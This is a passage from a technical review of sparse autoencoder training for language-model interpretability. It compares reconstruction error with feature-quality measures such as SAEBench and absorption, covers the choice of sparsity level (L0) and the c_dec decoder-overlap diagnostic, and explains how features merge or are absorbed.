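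These results support using MSE to choose a dictionary size when L0 is fixed, but not when L0 varies. Raising L0 always lowers MSE, but it improves some other measures and worsens others. Gao and colleagues showed this conflict most directly by replacing the latents' real activations with N2G's predictions and running GPT-2 on the result. Among SAEs with the same number of latents, those with a lower L0 preserved more of GPT-2's performance, despite their higher MSE. N2G's simple patterns described their latents well enough to outweigh the poorer reconstruction.

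Comparisons between SAE designs also gave some evidence that lower MSE goes with better features. At a similar L0, TopK SAEs had a lower MSE than standard L1 SAEs, and their probe losses were generally lower too. Their N2G explanations had more than 1.5 times the recall of those for the L1 SAEs and at least 90% of the precision. But Gao and colleagues called the probe measure "quite noisy", and N2G can capture only simple patterns.

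### Comparing designs with SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most researchers were judging new designs by the sparsity-reconstruction curve. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and evaluated them with eight measures. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000. Most of the analysis concerns the largest SAEs on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

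| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts well from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a latent predicts which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can identify a concept such as a profession |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples that more specific latents cover |
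| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can move Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms that class's classifier but not the others |

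Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Annealing (which changes the penalty during training) and standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Loss recovered correctly ranked the standard SAEs last, since every other design also beat them on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

Someone who chose a design by MSE at a fixed L0 would have rejected Matryoshka SAEs, the design that separated concepts best. They came fifth of seven on reconstruction, but for L0 between 40 and 200 they were best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage of hierarchical designs on absorption and SCR at 30–40%. The nested dictionaries make a Matryoshka SAE's full reconstruction somewhat less accurate, but they keep its early latents general.

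However, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead when L0 was above 200, and their advantage on SCR did not appear on the smaller model Pythia-160M. Surprisingly, standard ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 were the best at identifying a concept from a single latent, although they had the worst reconstruction.

Anthropic's claim was about runs that share a loss function, so disagreement between designs does not refute it. SAEBench's comparison of dictionary sizes is a closer test, because it compares SAEs of the same design. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse for most designs other than Matryoshka. So within most designs, better reconstruction went with latents that were easier to interpret but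 separated concepts less well.

Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR still fell with dictionary size when they deleted more than 20 latents. This suggests that the decline did not occur only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They think it is more likely that larger dictionaries split one concept among many latents, so that no small group contains all of it. This could also explain why Gao and colleagues found that quality generally improved with size. Their probe uses only the best latent for each task, so its score does not drop if dozens of other latents carry parts of the same concept.

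The comparison is not perfectly controlled. It averages over SAEs with an L0 from 40 to 200, and dictionaries of every size trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones used more compute. SAEBench also does not plot quality against the full L1 loss at a fixed λ.

Many of the SAEBench measures reached most of their final value after 50 million of a run's 500 million training tokens, then improved slowly. Karvonen and colleagues warn that small gains in a score may hide larger improvements in the latents. Unless they do, the falling loss late in training brings little benefit that SAEBench can detect.

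### How far to trust the quality measures

If loss and a measure of quality disagree, either could be wrong. Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench tested the quality measures, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, using two architectures, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, with k set to 50 and to 100 for each. For each measure, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints of one run. A ratio of 1 means the SAEs differ by no more than the noise.

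| Measure | Signal-to-noise ratio | Trend during training |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 14.2 | Improves |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 | Improves |
| Standard sparse probing | 1.8–4.2 | Improves |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | Improves |
| SCR | 1.5–3.9 | Mostly worsens |
| TPP | 1.1–3.9 | Improves when deleting a few latents, worsens when deleting many |

Part of MSE's lead was guaranteed because two of the SAEs used 100 latents per token and the other two used 50. An SAE with more active latents reconstructs better whether or not those latents represent anything useful.

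In a harder comparison, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAE variants that differed only in how many nested dictionaries the training loss sampled at each step, using three random seeds for each. Their ranking by MSE was the same every time, and the variant that sampled the fewest nested dictionaries came first. Only seven of the audit's 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the noise, and three of those seven were reconstruction measures.

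A stable ranking can still be wrong. Each extra nested dictionary is another constraint on the full reconstruction, so MSE should be lower with fewer of them, even if more would give better latents. With five latents per probe, sae-probes also gave the same winner for all three seeds, but it was a different SAE from the one with the lowest MSE.

The measures broadly agreed on how to rank very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but for the four similar SAEs the correlation was only 0.08. Anthropic's rule of adopting changes that lower the loss by 1% involves comparing similar SAEs, so the available measures can't show with much confidence whether such changes improve the features.

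Evaluation scores also vary randomly between runs, so a small difference between two scores may not reflect a real difference between SAEs. Chanin scored one published SAE five times with different seeds and worked out how far apart two single scores must be to show a real difference. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents. For TPP with ten latents deleted, the standard deviation was 39% of the score.

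Some measures also depend only on when latents fire, so they don't test the decoder columns that make up the dictionary. Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a trained SAE, so that every latent still fired on the same tokens but pointed in the wrong direction. This ruins the reconstruction, but the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and sparse probing fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Anthropic's contrastive and sort evaluations also use only the latents' activations, so they should miss this fault too.

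### Tests on known features

Synthetic data lets us check both the quality measures and reconstruction against the true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the benchmark of 16,384 known features described earlier, covering five designs and seven values of L0. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so Chanin expected it to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Chanin compared each SAE's benchmark scores with how closely its decoder columns matched the true feature directions.

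Sparse probing tracked recovery of the true directions reasonably well. With 16 latents per probe, the rank correlation was 0.49 for tasks about a single common feature and 0.87 for tasks that combined two or three. It was close to zero for single features too rare for the SAE to have learned, as it should be. But the correlation for these rare features rose to about 0.7 on variants of the data where features fired more often or varied more in strength. Probe accuracy also reached its ceiling early. It was above 99% on the single-feature tasks for almost every SAE, although recovery of the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

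SCR and TPP did not reliably track recovery. With ten latents deleted, TPP had no correlation with recovery, and SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR's correlation with recovery was 0.65 with ten latents deleted but −0.64 with 500. Chanin advises against using either measure. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which they led. SCR still correlates positively with recovery when 20 latents are deleted, as in SAEBench's main results, but on one variant of the synthetic data the correlation was slightly negative even with ten.

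The synthetic data also independently supports the Matryoshka result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at matched L0, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs best matched the true features, both in their directions and in when they fired, although they explained relatively little of the variance. Their F1 score peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained directly on the labelled activations.

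Matching pursuit SAEs, by contrast, had the best reconstruction of any design but recovered the true features poorly. They choose latents one at a time by finding the dictionary column that best matches the activation vector, subtracting that column's contribution, and repeating the search on what is left.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more but recovered the features less well, because they used accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. A more powerful encoder can therefore lower MSE without learning a better dictionary, which supports the concern that led Bricken and colleagues to choose a simple encoder.

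Correlated features caused a milder version of the same problem. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made features more likely to fire together, every design except Matryoshka explained more variance, but the latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. This fits the earlier argument about merged latents.

Standard L1 SAEs usually did poorly in these experiments, and they did poorly on every measure when the features had a deeper hierarchy. But when feature strengths varied very widely, L1 SAEs recovered the true directions better than any other design, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why. The results do not test the full L1 loss, because the controller that matched L0 gave each run its own coefficient.

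The benchmark would make that test easy to run. A researcher could fix λ and the number of latents, train L1 SAEs with different learning rates, training lengths and seeds, and plot each run's final loss against its recovery of the true features. Each SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one H100, so 40 runs would take 10 to 13 hours. Applying the result to language models would be harder, because the benchmark assumes that every feature is a single direction, and nobody knows how much correlation or hierarchy to include.

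### Whether interpretable latents steer better

Some researchers want to interpret latents and also use them to steer language models. To steer a model towards a concept, they add a latent's decoder column to the model's activations while it generates text. If more interpretable dictionaries were also better for steering, a loss that predicted interpretability would be useful for both purposes.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs of about 16,000 latents each. They covered three language models, five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. For interpretability, they used SAEBench's automated score on 1,000 latents per SAE. For steering, they took 100 latents from each SAE and changed the activations as follows:

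$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{steer}}=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,m_f\,\mathbf{v}_f$$

Here v_f is the latent's decoder column, m_f is a typical scale for the latent, such as its largest activation, and α sets the strength. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0. The team tried six strengths, chose the best on five instructions, and calculated the final score on five others.

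Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298 between interpretability and steering, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Kendall's τ measures how often two rankings agree on which member of a pair is better. Without ties, a value of 0.298 means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship was strongest for sparse SAEs and disappeared at high L0:

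| Approximate L0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row has just 15 SAEs, and only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. The rows also mix the three language models, so part of each correlation may reflect differences between models. Within each language model, the correlations were 0.22, 0.31 and 0.46. Within a single SAE design, they ranged from −0.20 for Gated SAEs to 0.42 for JumpReLU SAEs, with 0.36 for standard L1 SAEs.

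Most latents steered badly in the earlier version of the study, where Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report average steering scores of only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. The averages rose to between 0.29 and 0.40 when they selected the latents whose amplification most changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. Some of this gain may be luck, because they tried several subsets and kept the one that steered best for each SAE.

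After this selection, interpretability no longer predicted the improvement. Its rank correlation with the percentage gain in steering score was −0.07 (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). Percentage gain is an awkward measure because an SAE with a low starting score can easily double it. In the 2026 version, Wang and colleagues also compare interpretability with the steering score itself after selection, and again report a correlation of about zero.

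Chanin's shuffled decoder suggests one reason for the weak relationship between interpretability and steering. The automated interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, while steering depends on the direction of its decoder column. MSE depends on both, so it might predict steering better than the interpretability score does. Wang and colleagues did not compare steering with reconstruction error or the training loss.

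## Checking whether the sparsity level is wrong

Most comparisons between dictionaries hold L0 fixed, but the L0 they use may itself be a poor choice. Researchers disagree about whether there is a correct value. Some treat L0 as a free choice along the trade-off between readability and reconstruction, with any reasonably low value as legitimate as any other. Researchers who judge designs by the sparsity-reconstruction curve usually assume something like this. Others hold that each set of activations has a correct L0, roughly the number of features that are really active on an average token, and that an SAE trained at a different L0 learns the wrong directions.

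The main argument for the second view is in *Sparse but Wrong*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in 2025 and revised for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### Toy models with a known L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to fire together with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on this data because that design lets a researcher set L0 directly, even to a non-integer value.

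At an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. At an L0 of 1.8, training started from the correct dictionary and moved away from it. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the first feature tended not to fire with the others, those latents gained a negative component of it instead. The second case may be more troubling for language models, because most concepts rarely appear together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

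The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures.

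Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its MSE was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents. The correct SAE has a high error because it must leave out about six of the eleven active features, each with a strength close to 1. The trained SAE's error is 44% lower because its latents also include parts of features that the L0 limit prevents it from representing separately.

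The trained SAE reconstructed better than the correct one whenever L0 was below 11. A researcher who found the correct dictionary would therefore reject it based on the sparsity-reconstruction curve. This is stronger evidence against the curve than the Matryoshka results, because here the rejected dictionary is known to be correct.

### Why reconstruction error rewards mixing

As a smaller example, suppose there are two perpendicular features of strength 1, and an SAE can use only one latent per input. The second latent points along the second feature. The first latent could point along the first feature or tilt towards the second, combining two parts of the first feature with one part of the second.

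| Active features | Share of inputs | Squared error, correct latent | Squared error, tilted latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 15% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second only | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 10% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The tilt makes the first feature slightly harder to reconstruct when it fires alone, but captures much of the second feature when both fire, so the average error halves.

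Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for any number of features. If a latent tilts by a small amount ε towards a feature that the SAE sometimes has to leave out, the tilt removes error proportional to ε and adds error proportional to ε². A small enough tilt always lowers the error, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum.

The proof assumes an SAE without offsets whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. Under those assumptions, features that ever fire together should mix positively, even if they are unrelated. In the experiments, unrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The decoder's offset probably explains the difference, because it can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents only have to account for departures from that average. The proof explains why there is pressure for features to mix, but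 their correlation seems to determine whether they mix positively or negatively.

The proof's condition also matters for TopK SAEs, because it is met whenever an input has more active features than the number of latents the SAE can use for it. If inputs have 11 active features on average, many will have more than 11. A TopK SAE with k = 11 can't use extra latents on those inputs, whereas a BatchTopK SAE can do so by using fewer on simpler inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK SAEs but expect their results to apply to them, though a TopK SAE may need a k well above the true average.

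### Why too many active latents also cause mixing

When L0 is too high, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct the input as well as the correct one. Suppose one latent points along feature A minus a little of feature B, and another points along B minus a little of A. The SAE can still reconstruct either feature alone perfectly by firing both latents. Many such dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, and training can settle on any of them.

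An earlier blog post, *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, shows this in a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong. The latents for rare features were most affected when L0 was too high, and those for common features when it was too low. Tang and colleagues likewise found that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs consistently failed to recover features without enough pressure towards sparsity.

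Starting too sparse does more lasting damage than starting too dense. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE whose L0 began at 20 and fell to the correct value of 11, and it learned the right features. In another SAE, L0 began at 2 and rose to 11, and many of the latents were still wrong at the end of training.

The blog post also describes training SAEs with two reconstruction losses at once, one at an L0 of 4 and the other at 8. With equal weights, some mixing remained. With 20 times as much weight on the loss at 8, the SAE recovered all the features, although neither L0 was correct. A researcher would still have to find suitable weights for a real model, whose true features are unknown.

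### Measuring overlap in the decoder

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic for SAEs trained on real activations. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their decoder columns should point in more similar directions. For a dictionary with m columns d₁ to dₘ, the measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\big|$$

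Computing it means scaling every column to length one, taking the dot product of every pair, and averaging the absolute values. For 32,768 latents, the full matrix of dot products has about 1.1 billion entries and takes up 4 GB at 32-bit precision, so wider dictionaries may have to be processed in blocks.

The value of c_dec is only meaningful compared with that of other SAEs of the same width on the same activations. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent also contained the same feature with a weight of 0.2, that would add 0.04 to each pair's cosine, which is easily visible above the background. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the features had to share 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped.

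This diagnostic is the main change between versions of the paper. The earlier diagnostic projected training activations onto the decoder columns, and the introduction of the ICML version still describes that method. The new one needs only the decoder weights. The revised paper keeps a supplementary histogram of the projections, in which a wide hump around zero suggests mixing.

A low c_dec does not show that a dictionary is good, because an untrained decoder with random columns would also score close to the minimum. Chanin's shuffled decoder would score the same as the original, since shuffling leaves the set of pairs unchanged. A high c_dec can also occur without mixing, if the model's own features share a common direction.

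### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with three seeds at each L0. They compared c_dec with sparse probing on more than 100 classification tasks.

For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, so the exact minimum was not very informative. They used the "elbow" instead, the point just before c_dec jumps as L0 falls. In both models the elbow was at an L0 of about 200, where probing performance also peaked. For layer 12 of Gemma, they estimate a correct L0 of 200–250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that common SAEs are too sparse.

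The agreement with probing is useful evidence because probing relies on labelled text and c_dec does not. But the differences in probing performance are modest. At layer 12, F1 with 16 latents ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, while L0 varied from about ten to the thousands. An SAE with the wrong L0 can therefore be nearly as useful for probing as one with the right L0.

The best L0 for probing may also differ from the true L0. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later synthetic benchmark, raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, so F1 partly reflects a balance between missed and false detections. The benchmark's true L0 is 34, but they chose 25 for several experiments because it seemed to suit most designs.

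The difference may arise partly because the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features. *Sparse but Wrong* includes a simpler case, an SAE with 25 latents for 50 features. Both c_dec and direct comparison with the true features indicated an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common, instead of 11. Even there, the latents contained some of the features that the SAE had no room for. The correct L0 therefore depends on the dictionary's width as well as the activations, so a target found at one width should not be reused at another.

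A single average L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma's layer 12, most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, but a second hump appeared at high values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, performed much better in probing than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, and their c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 250–300.

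Much of this evidence comes from the same two researchers and from closely related toy models, and the tests on language models cover only a few layers. The claim that too low an L0 causes mixing is well supported when features are linear and correlated, but it is much less certain that an L0 of 200 is about right for Gemma.

### What carries over to L1 SAEs

*Sparse but Wrong* does not test L1 SAEs. Its closest experiment uses JumpReLU SAEs, in which a sparsity coefficient also determines L0 indirectly. In the 50-feature model, L0 stays near the correct value over a wide range of coefficients. A similar plateau in a sweep on real activations would be a useful hint about the correct L0.

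There is less reason to expect a plateau with an L1 penalty. The JumpReLU SAEs used a tanh penalty, which shrinks strong activations only a little. The shrinkage from an L1 penalty creates an incentive to mix features even when the SAE has enough active latents.

For example, take two perpendicular features of strength 10 at λ = 5. When both fire, shrinkage leaves 2.5 of each unexplained. Tilting the first latent by about 6° towards the second feature recovers part of this shortfall and lowers the loss by 3.6. When the first feature fires alone, the same tilt raises the loss by 0.75. The tilt is therefore worthwhile if the two features fire together at least a fifth as often as the first fires alone. At λ = 2, it saves only 1.7 and costs 0.9, so they would have to fire together about half as often. (These figures assume ideal activations and no decoder offset, so they probably overstate the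 pressure to mix unrelated features.)

Lowering λ gradually weakens this pressure, but it doesn't disappear at any L0. An L1 SAE also has some protection against being too dense, because the penalty favours one latent per feature over two unless λ is very small. An L1 SAE should therefore have a broad range of tolerable coefficients instead of a single correct L0. This fits the SAEBench results, where L1 SAEs with an L0 above 200 do well on single-latent probing.

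An L0 of 200 should not become a target for L1 SAEs, though, because their L0 often includes many very weak activations. The same L0 may therefore represent fewer meaningful latents in an L1 SAE than in a BatchTopK SAE.

### A check to run after a λ sweep

The check needs no labelled data and adds little to the cost of a sweep:

1. Train five or six SAEs that differ only in λ, and include some with an L0 well above the one you expect to use. Wang and colleagues searched coefficients from 0.012 to 0.06 for their standard L1 SAEs, aiming to cover L0 values from about 50 to 820.
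2. Remove dead latents from each dictionary. Their columns would otherwise count towards c_dec, and their number usually changes with λ.
3. Compute c_dec for each SAE and plot it against L0.
4. Start at the high-L0 end and look for the point where c_dec begins to climb steeply as L0 falls. Values of λ beyond that point are probably too large.
5. Choose among the remaining values with a labelled task or by reading latents.

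If c_dec is still falling at the highest L0 in the sweep, the elbow may lie beyond it, so it is worth training at a smaller λ. A flat curve gives no reason to prefer one coefficient over another. A rise at the high end suggests that λ is too small, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found c_dec less reliable there. They recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, and consider it most valuable for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

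Training a new SAE at the smaller λ is better than continuing to train one that was too sparse, because the toy SAE that started too sparse never fully recovered. Anthropic raises λ from zero, so its SAEs approach their final L0 from the dense side, which was the safer direction in that experiment.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training to minimise c_dec. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Because c_dec responds slowly to changes in L0 and is nearly flat above the correct value, the procedure can easily overshoot and damage the SAE.

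### Whether different uses need different sparsity

Karvonen and colleagues concluded from SAEBench that no single L0 is best for every task. A lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while a higher one reduced absorption and improved reconstruction and the RAVEL and TPP scores. Sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes best at intermediate values. They suggested an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise, which is below the 200–250 that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for the same layer of Gemma.

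Chanin's doubts about SCR and TPP weaken some of this evidence. The better interpretability at low L0 is also hard to weigh, because automated scores ignore the decoder and can miss the mixing that c_dec is meant to detect. The other measures still conflict, and even a correct dictionary would not remove that conflict entirely, because a person reading latents benefits from having fewer of them, while someone replacing a layer's activations needs a complete reconstruction.

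Applied studies report similar results. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses SAE latents to adjust for confounding factors in text when estimating a causal effect. Among TopK SAEs with k from 8 to 64, the sparser ones generally gave more accurate estimates, but the denser ones gave confidence intervals that contained the true effect more often. The study suggests choosing k based on which matters more. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses SAE latents to guide the creation of training data. Raising k from 10 to 40 improved reconstruction but changed the final results only slightly. Neither study tested an L0 near 200, so they don't rule out that a much denser SAE would have done better on every measure.

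A reader of *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* accepted the idea of a correct L0 only if the goal is to extract the model's "true features". Much of the disagreement goes away once the goal is specified. People who want to learn which concepts a model represents, or to steer it with single latents, have good reason to avoid an L0 that mixes concepts in the same latent, but anyone who only needs a good classifier can choose the L0 that classifies best.

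The same reader asked what should happen if there is an almost endless series of ever rarer features. The reply was that the number active on any one input is still, hopefully, small. But if many of the active features are very weak, the count depends on how weak a feature can be and still matter, which may vary by use.

Later methods still require the researcher to choose a sparsity level. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs and picks the coefficient with the highest average monosemanticity score, provided that reconstruction is no worse than without the penalty. If k is below the true L0, that condition could exclude the correct dictionary, which would reconstruct worse than one that mixes features. *SoftSAE* (2026) predicts how many latents each input needs, which should help when some inputs contain more features than others, but the researcher still has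 to set the average number.

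## Recognising a low-loss dictionary with poor features

A dictionary can have a sensible L0 and a low loss and still contain misleading latents. In some of the failures researchers have reported, the training loss is lower for the wrong dictionary, so minimising the loss makes the problem worse. In others, a test gives high scores to poor latents, or SAEs perform a task worse than a simpler method does, whatever their loss.

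### Merged features

Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and each has a strength of 1. When both are present, an SAE with a separate latent for each has an L1 of 2. A single latent whose column points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the vector just as well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by about 0.59λ.

Shrinkage makes little difference to the incentive to merge latents. For two concepts of strength 10 at λ = 5, the earlier formula for a single latent gives a loss of 87.5 with separate latents and 64.5 with a merged one. At λ = 2, the losses are 38 and 27.3. A smaller λ weakens the incentive, but the merged latent has the lower loss at any λ small enough for the separate latents to fire.

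The best dictionary overall depends on how often each concept occurs alone. If neither ever occurs alone, one merged latent is enough, and the data contain nothing that would separate them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, reconstruction objectives can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. If both concepts sometimes occur alone, the SAE needs a third latent to get the saving, which takes the place of some other feature. A wider dictionary has more room for such combinations.

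A researcher can test a suspected merger by writing text that contains one of the concepts without the other. If the encoder and decoder point the same way and the offset is small, a merged latent will fire at about half its usual strength. A latent for one concept will fire fully on that concept and not at all on the other.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to discourage blended latents during training. A second, much smaller SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's decoder columns from a few shared directions, and training penalises the main SAE for each column that the smaller one rebuilds easily. On GPT-2 large, with L0 fixed at 64, this raised the reconstruction error by 9.3% and the average automated interpretability score by 7.6%. These were BatchTopK SAEs, whose loss is essentially the reconstruction error, so the SAE with the worse loss had the better interpretability score.

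However, the improvement was small. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, and only 51.6% of the latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. The strongest penalties raised the error by 13–20% and made latents fire together more often, so a higher loss is not a sign of quality either.

Levinson's examples also show that a latent that blends two meanings can score higher than latents that separate them. The ordinary SAE had one latent for both senses of the word "too", "excessively" and "also", which scored 0.73. The modified SAE had a latent for each sense, and these scored 0.68 and 0.17.

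Merging is evidence against using the loss as a proxy for dictionary quality, because merging lowers the loss even when the concepts are distinct. It is weaker evidence against SAEs in general. If a model always uses two concepts together, one latent for both may be a reasonable description of what the model does.

### Feature absorption

When one concept never occurs without another, the arrangement with the lowest loss is more misleading than an ordinary merger. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE that already has a latent for "short" can add the "starts with S" direction to that latent's column. Its general "starts with S" latent can then stay off for "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. Unlike an ordinary merger, it needs no additional latents.

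Chanin and colleagues prove that it lowers the L1 loss. Let f₁ be the general feature and f₂ the specific one, with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 gives the degree of absorption:

$$\text{encoder: } \mathbf{f}_1-\delta\mathbf{f}_2,\;\; \mathbf{f}_2\qquad\qquad \text{decoder: } \mathbf{f}_1,\;\; \mathbf{f}_2+\delta\mathbf{f}_1$$

When only f₁ is present, the general latent fires at 1 and the specific one is off. When both features are present, the general latent fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1, and the decoder outputs f₁ + f₂. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and only the penalty depends on δ.

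In the proof, the penalty when both features are present falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. That ignores the length of the specific latent's column, which grows to √(1 + δ²). Multiplying the activation by this length gives a smaller saving:

| Degree of absorption δ | Penalty on general latent | Penalty on specific latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
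| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The total still falls all the way to δ = 1, so the conclusion holds for the loss that Anthropic uses. The final row has the same loss as the merged latent above because the specific latent now merges the two features.

Chanin and colleagues then trained L1 SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could fire only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed arrangement for that pair and still recovered the other two.

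Absorption was partial when the data was less tidy. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent still fired alongside the specific feature's latent, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time, the general feature's latent fired at 0.67 whenever both features were present.

Absorption also occurs in real SAEs, such as one for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Its latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead. A linear classifier found a "starts with S" direction, and the column of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with it, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

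Switching off latent 1085 greatly reduced the language model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". This effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, so the language model was using the absorbed component.

The absorption rate measures how common this is. A token counts as absorbed if the linear classifier identified its first letter, all of the SAE's latents for that letter missed it, and one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the classifier's direction, had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the classifier got right.

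*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, since the metric misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. The metric also covers only first-letter features, and it doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token.

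With labels for a concept, one can look for absorption by training a linear classifier and reading the examples that the classifier gets right but the concept's latent misses. Absorption is likely if the same, more specific latent fires on many of those examples and its decoder column points partly along the classifier's direction. Without labels, a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder is a weaker hint. In the formula above, the general latent's encoder contains a negative amount of the specific feature, but its decoder column does not.

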